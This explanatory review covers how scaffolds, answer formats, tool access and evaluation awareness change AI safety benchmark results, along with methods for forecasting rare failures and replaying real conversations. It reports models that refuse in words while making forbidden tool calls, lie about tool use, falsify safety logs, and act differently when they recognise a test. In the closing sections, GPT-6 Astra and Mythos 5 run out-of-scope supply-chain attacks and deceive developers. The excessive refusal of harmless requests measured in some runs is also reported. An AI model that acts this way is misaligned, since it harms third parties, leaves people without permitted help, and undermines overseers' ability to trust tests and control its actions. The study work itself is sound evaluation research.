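A typical safety benchmark puts a question to a model and marks the answer, with no tools or surrounding software. Many people now run the same models inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, reviews drafts or operates a web browser. The benchmark score may not carry over to these systems, because the model may behave differently inside the scaffold or the scaffold may alter the question before the model answers it.

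### Four benchmarks in three scaffolds

In the preregistered study *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored answers. The models were the February 2026 versions of Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model shows social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

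One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another called the same model a second time to criticise its first answer, then let it revise that answer once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results.

On average, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as practically equal. ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin of direct prompting, but map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

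The 7.3 points depend on the mix of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | about −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.4 |

BBQ and TruthfulQA supply more than 60% of the questions. If all four benchmarks had counted equally, the average fall would have been about five points.

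The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or send email. The loop offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models called a tool in 24% of the runs for which Gringras has data. In the other runs, ReAct was little more than an instruction to think before answering.

The critic's effect was small on average but larger on some types of question. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The critic raised accuracy on these passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that do contain the answer.

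A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions caused this. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions on what to look for when reviewing. Bland instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than four points. Instructions to hunt aggressively for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, and the models more often answered "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

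### How map-reduce changes the question

Suppose a BBQ-style passage mentions that two colleagues, aged 25 and 70, missed an online meeting. The question is who had trouble with the software, and the options are the younger colleague, the older one and "cannot be determined". The last is correct. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The model reads the passage and splits the question into smaller ones, such as "What do we know about the two colleagues?" and "Who is more likely to struggle with meeting software?"
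2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one of these. A worker sees only its own sub-question, so it doesn't know that "cannot be determined" is an option. It may reply that older people tend to struggle more.
3. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question, the options and the workers' replies. It now has a reply in front of it that favours the older colleague.

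Gringras recorded the text that passed between these steps in 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. (Some of the questions had no options to begin with.)

He then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many answers were safe:

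| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% to 66% for the next three models and none for Llama. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for most models. The note to the workers may also have contributed to the recovery, since it changed their instructions too.

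A small test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, fits this explanation. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell four points with a LangChain map-reduce scaffold whose workers saw the original question, and 28 points with Gringras's version. Scaffolds with the same name can therefore affect scores very differently.

Anyone who runs these benchmarks through Gringras's map-reduce scaffold will get lower scores. But those scores are poor evidence that the scaffold makes a model more biased or less truthful in general, because the workers were not answering the benchmarks' questions.

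### Choosing an answer and writing one

Gringras also compared answer formats by having five models answer 220 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The questions came from five sets. Two of them, the knowledge test MMLU and ten factual questions about AI, served as controls.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Written answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
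| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without multiple-choice options, the safety scores rose by about 5 to 20 points, while the MMLU score fell. The fall fits earlier research by Myrzakhan and colleagues, who, according to Gringras, found that removing the options lowered accuracy by about 25 points on average. A tester therefore can't use one correction to convert multiple-choice scores into scores for written answers.

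The differences may come partly from the scoring. Software read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, but a Gemini model judged the written answers. A lenient judge would raise the safety scores even if the models were no safer. Another language model checked 30 of the written BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but a blind check by people would be more convincing.

The format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote out their answers. Gringras describes earlier findings as mixed. *Fake Alignment* reports a substantial gap between the two formats on the same safety questions, while *SafetyBench* reports that results in the two formats correlate. Both can be true, because scores can change substantially between formats while most models keep the same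 rank.

This format effect doesn't seem to explain the fall under map-reduce, because the two go in opposite directions. On BBQ and TruthfulQA, models did better when they answered the whole question in their own words, but worse when map-reduce hid the options from the workers. Perhaps the harm comes from answering a fragment of the question and then having to fit the reply to the original options. Gringras's experiments can't show whether this is right, because every call in the format comparison included the full question.

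### Opposite effects on the same questions

The average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy was close to zero, but the effects on individual models were not. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion (Gemini has no valid results on this benchmark):

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
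| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus resisted more than four times as often as Llama with direct prompting, but only slightly more often under map-reduce. A developer who used the average change of +0.4 points to predict the change for either model would have been badly wrong.

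The sub-questions may explain part of the difference. Half of Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus resisted in only 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. Only a quarter of Llama's sub-questions mentioned these things. This correlation is exploratory, though, and the questions that invite such mentions may also be the ones where disagreeing is hardest.

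Some of Opus's losses also come from answers the scoring software couldn't read. Under map-reduce, the software found no valid choice in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses and counted them as unsafe. Leaving those responses out reduces Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

Gringras built the study's test software mainly with Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Either could help or hurt Opus's scores in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, map-reduce still lowers the average score by 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. The size of Opus's gains and losses is less certain until someone repeats the test with independently built software.

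Gringras calculates that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold still matters, because its opposite effects cancel out in the 0.5% figure, and the 15.1% largely reflects how much harder the sycophancy questions are than the BBQ ones. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

### How reliable is a single safety score?

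A company might want to average all these results into one safety score per model. Gringras used generalizability theory, which splits variation in scores into its sources, to estimate how reliably such a score would rank models. If reliability were high, a model with a better average would probably stay ahead with other scaffolds and safety benchmarks.

The estimated reliability is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.251 puts about two thirds of pairs of models in the right order. That share would be 50%, the same as guessing, at the low end of the interval and 89% at the high end.

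The estimate is based on only five models and changes a lot with small choices of method. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37. About 59% of the variance comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, so mixing different properties in a single score is a bigger problem than the scaffold.

These figures are a good reason not to approve or block a model's release based on this average. The average could still be useful, because its true reliability could be high. The figures don't apply to narrower claims, such as that one model is less sycophantic than another in a particular scaffold. Adding tests would raise reliability only slowly, since Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks.

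Bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusal are only proxies for the dangers that most worry safety researchers. Gringras did not test help with weapons, hacking or deception. His closest test was the benchmark that includes harmful requests, where the higher average score hides a decline in refusals of those requests. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama's refusals of harmful ones fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because three quarters of the requests are harmless, a model that refuses less of everything can score higher.

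### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and mostly check this by reading the models' replies. But an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by changing a record or transferring money.

An early comparison used BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that, when the requests were not reworded, GPT-4o went along with 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025) reports that, after people reworded the requests, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. The rise from 12% to 74% is a better measure of the effect of changing the setting, because the later results also include the effect of rewording.

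*AgentHarm* (2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several tool calls. Its harm score depends on ability as well as willingness, so an agent can get a low score by refusing or by failing to finish the task. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without any attempt to get around its safety training, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*. That score is worrying, but without a matching chat score it doesn't show how much access to tools changed the model's behavior.

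Later studies still find a gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the same model refused 58% of harmful requests with chatbot inputs but only 3% of the same requests with agent inputs.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in a chat version and in matching versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or skipped a required approval.

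Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The last column below follows from the published rates by arithmetic:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call where it had not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
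| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so a refusal in chat was some evidence of safer behaviour with tools. But the order of the five models in chat had almost no correlation with their order with tools, although five models are too few to generalise from. Qwen, for example, had the second-highest refusal rate in chat and made the most unsafe calls.

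The comparison isn't exact, because the versions of the requests for models with tools name specific tools and the chat versions don't. Some low rates also reflect how rarely a model called tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models from late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models had tools available in every run, so the paper compared what a model wrote with what it did in the same run. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of those runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the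 time.

Models sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and still refused in writing. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude, the share was 7%. The scoring is strict, however, because in most of the test's domains any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. A model that opens a file, finds sensitive data in it and then declines to share it is therefore scored as unsafe.

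### Why refusals may not carry over

One possible explanation is that safety training consists mostly of chat, so models learn more about which words to avoid than which actions to avoid. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls it recorded came in the same turn as a written refusal. Further training on written refusals did not reliably prevent such calls.

Measurements inside the models also fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and found that it was weaker when the models had tools in four of the five they tested. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal therefore seems to be part of the cause. These results don't show what the companies trained their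 models on, and newer models may have had more training on harmful tool use.

Harm can also be spread over several steps that each look harmless alone. This may matter for long tasks like those in *AgentHarm*, but it can't fully explain the gap between direct prompting and agent runs. Gupta and colleagues still found a gap with a minimal scaffold that had no planning or memory. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 runs in which a model refused in words but attempted a forbidden action, even though its system prompt included an instruction to check that requests were authorised. In 167 of those runs, the model attempted only one forbidden call.

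Agent software also instructs the model to complete tasks. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals fell on four benchmarks once models could look up information, and suggests that instructions such as "search the web" steer a model towards finishing the task. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, a safety reminder in the system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, while encouragement to use tools lowered it to 16%. A refusal rate measured with one system prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and tools.

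Part of the gap may come from measuring different things. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations rose from 0% for a chatbot to as much as 85% once the model had tools. But a chatbot without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation, so the 0% may not be evidence that it would have refused. Results also depend on how violations are detected. Gringras's keyword search flagged 39.3% of the intermediate answers he examined as leaking information, while a language model judging the same answers flagged 4.4%.

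A fairer comparison would keep the request and the system prompt the same and add only the tools. It would count any help with the harmful goal in both settings, whether in words or actions. It would also include harmless tasks, because an agent that does nothing makes no unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues almost eliminated unsafe calls by strengthening the refusal signal, but only at levels that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the models' output.

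## Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in deployment?

A model that writes working instructions for a poison once in a thousand test attempts can write them, but it may do so at a different rate in deployment. The rate also depends on what people ask, how many times they ask, which safeguards surround the model, and whether the model classifies the situation as a test. A tester who uses the test rate to predict the deployment rate must either assume that these conditions stay the same or correct for the differences.

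### Rare failures in large numbers

If a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because a rate that high would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. If people then use the model 100 million times in similar ways, a rate at that limit would lead to about 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure over the same number of uses, the developer would need 300 million trials with no failures.

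Safety benchmarks usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, and testers often take only one answer to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any trick to get around the models' safety training, and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

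| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 look equally safe with one answer per request, but Llama is ten percentage points worse with 10,000. The judge's mistakes also add up over that many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. It flagged at least one of Olmo's answers on 17.9% of requests, which implies a false-alarm rate of no more than about 2 in 100,000 on Olmo's answers, but it may have made more mistakes with the other models.

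Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers by changing its internal signals, sample from the copy, and then correct for the steering. Suppose the copy gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 1,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the total is 0.05 in 500, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. On their benchmarks, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

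### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

Importance sampling measures the risk of one known query. The public will send millions of others, and the most dangerous are probably not in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst of these queries would be.

They start by giving each test query a risk score, called its elicitation probability, instead of a pass or a fail. This is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may pass all 1,000 queries in a test while the queries' elicitation probabilities range from one in a billion to one in ten thousand.

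The next step is to see how the largest probabilities grow as the set of queries grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the single worst query has one in 10,000. The last two rows are the forecast:

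| How rare the query is | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

So the developer should expect 100,000 similar queries to include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test produced it nearly that often.

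Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when people send each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

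To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 queries asking for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results on larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

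Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were about very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This difference is useful because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

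Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas. This takes little compute, but an attacker could use any correct wording. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk in this test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

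### When the inputs change

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. This assumption is the weakest point in any forecast for a real product, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when it fails. Suppose one deployment query in 100,000 belongs to a type missing from the test set, such as requests in a rare language, and the model fails on 10% of them. Even a random sample of 1,000 deployment queries would have only about a 1% chance of including one, and without one the ten highest scores would not reflect the problem. In 100 million uses, queries of this type would cause about 100 failures.

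Attackers change their inputs deliberately, and one who rewrites a request after a refusal is no longer sending the kind of query the developer sampled. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even without any attempt to trick the model, could shift its risk by several orders of magnitude. If only the mix of tested query types changes, a developer can reweight the results, but this doesn't work for a type that nobody tested because its rate was never measured.

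The forecast can also fail when the inputs stay the same. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a different random test set may give a different line, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check because generating that many would cost too much.

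### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take the inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
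2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Language models read the replies, first to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and then to count the known kinds. The rate in the sample is the forecast.
4. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.4. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

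| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast almost exactly matched the threefold rise in lying about tools. It predicted that calculator hacking would become less common, but calculator hacking became more common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

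Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simple rule of assuming that the new model misbehaves as often as the old one. The results did not support this hypothesis. The forecasts beat the rule in 11 of the 20 categories but were slightly worse on the average score (p = 0.66). They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so the method seems good at detecting large changes. OpenAI's summary emphasises these categories, but a developer learns which ones they are only after the release. In the other nine, the simple rule is by definition accurate to within a factor of 1.5.

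Replayed conversations predicted changes in disallowed content better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, the replayed conversations predicted the right direction for 12 of 13 large changes, and the difficult prompts did so for 7. With small changes included, the replayed conversations were right for 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts for 16.

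In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the team filed them in two rounds. It filed the first before the release, then improved its software and filed new forecasts six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the inputs were the same, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay software. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Users' requests had changed little between these releases, but they might change much more after a release that gave the model new tools.

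The same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so if they miss a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will still look accurate. The sample also leaves out business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files, and it is too small for very rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

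Agent runs are harder to replay because the web pages and files they used may have changed, and because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, giving it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

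Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which model had the lower rate 64% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

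Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in several ways that give very different numbers. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. For the broadest measure, they counted metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

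| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations resemble real ones much more than they resemble the tests for scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim). Reports of evaluation awareness should name the measure used, because results can differ greatly between measures. In the SWE-bench row, GPT-5.2 identified every programming transcript as a test when asked, yet it never mentioned an alignment test while it was working. Recognising a test is also partly trivial, since an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py makes it obvious.

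Training can make a model mention tests more often even when nobody intends it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) announced a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), returns to one of the study's findings. During part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage rewarded ability, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not making such remarks in all tests.

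### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. If recognition does change its behaviour, the test result becomes a mixture. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the runs in a test, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

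Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and misbehaves in 2.8% of all test runs. If a newer version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%, although real users are no safer. A tester who knows only the first version's two figures can still calculate that it misbehaves in at most 14% of unrecognised runs (2.8% / 0.2), which would be the rate if all the misbehaviour came from those runs. With 99% recognition, this method gives no useful limit. Testers may also underestimate recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

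One test asks o3 to fill in a survey privately and then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers look power-seeking. As training went on, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but at the end it took the misaligned action about as often as it had at the start.

A convincing experiment on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour keeps the task the same and varies only that awareness. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough, because a scenario that looks artificial may also tempt the model less. OpenAI reports that its joint study with Apollo Research found that o3's awareness of being tested had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved.

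The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a second-hand account of an experiment that used activation steering. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Steering can also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour, so the rise would be better evidence if steering of the same strength in random directions did not produce it.

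Incentives can also affect how much a model reasons about being tested. In another of OpenAI's experiments, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in one where a low score would block deployment. Both versions looked equally like tests, so how much a model thinks about being tested doesn't depend only on how much the setting looks like a test.

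Later safety training makes the results harder to interpret. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% before this training to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well or learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched. On the quiz, however, both rates rose, with misaligned actions going from 1.7% to 10.8%.

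Testers of newer models face the same problem. According to the Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports reasoning about grading separately from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on such reasoning. The distinction is useful, but both measurements depend on what testers can observe. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. A low rate of remarks about tests is therefore weaker evidence of low evaluation awareness in Astra than it was in o3.

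### Results with the safeguards switched off

Commercial models run behind safeguards such as classifiers, separate programs that detect and block forbidden activity. Testers often switch these safeguards off to see what the model itself does. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra running without the classifiers that block hacking. The agents worked in a simulation with no connection to live systems. UK AISI counted how often they carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of their task. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

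*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

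Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The automated reply probably matters a good deal, because a human supervisor could have said no.

The 29.2% is not the share of public Astra sessions that end in an attack. For that, we would also need to know how often the public puts Astra in a comparable situation and how often the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose one session in 10,000 offers such an opportunity and the safeguards stop 99% of the attacks. The rate would be

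0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01

or about 3 in 10 million sessions. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it is ten times higher. UK AISI's test supplies only the middle number, and that number comes from one simulation.

The result implies that the public version's safety depends partly on its safeguards, unless OpenAI changed the model's behaviour before release. UK AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks. OpenAI explains that they are meant both to stop malicious people from using Astra and to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions. A classifier that works well against users who ask for an attack may work less well against an attack that nobody requested, so each purpose needs its own test. UK AISI adds that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

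UK AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the rate in either direction. A model might attack more freely if it believes no real person will suffer, or behave better if it suspects a test.

Some evidence comes from outside a simulation, though for other models. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and UK AISI is unsure how far the model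 realised it was dealing with real people. OpenAI points out that the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet, which UK AISI accepts as a possible contributing cause.

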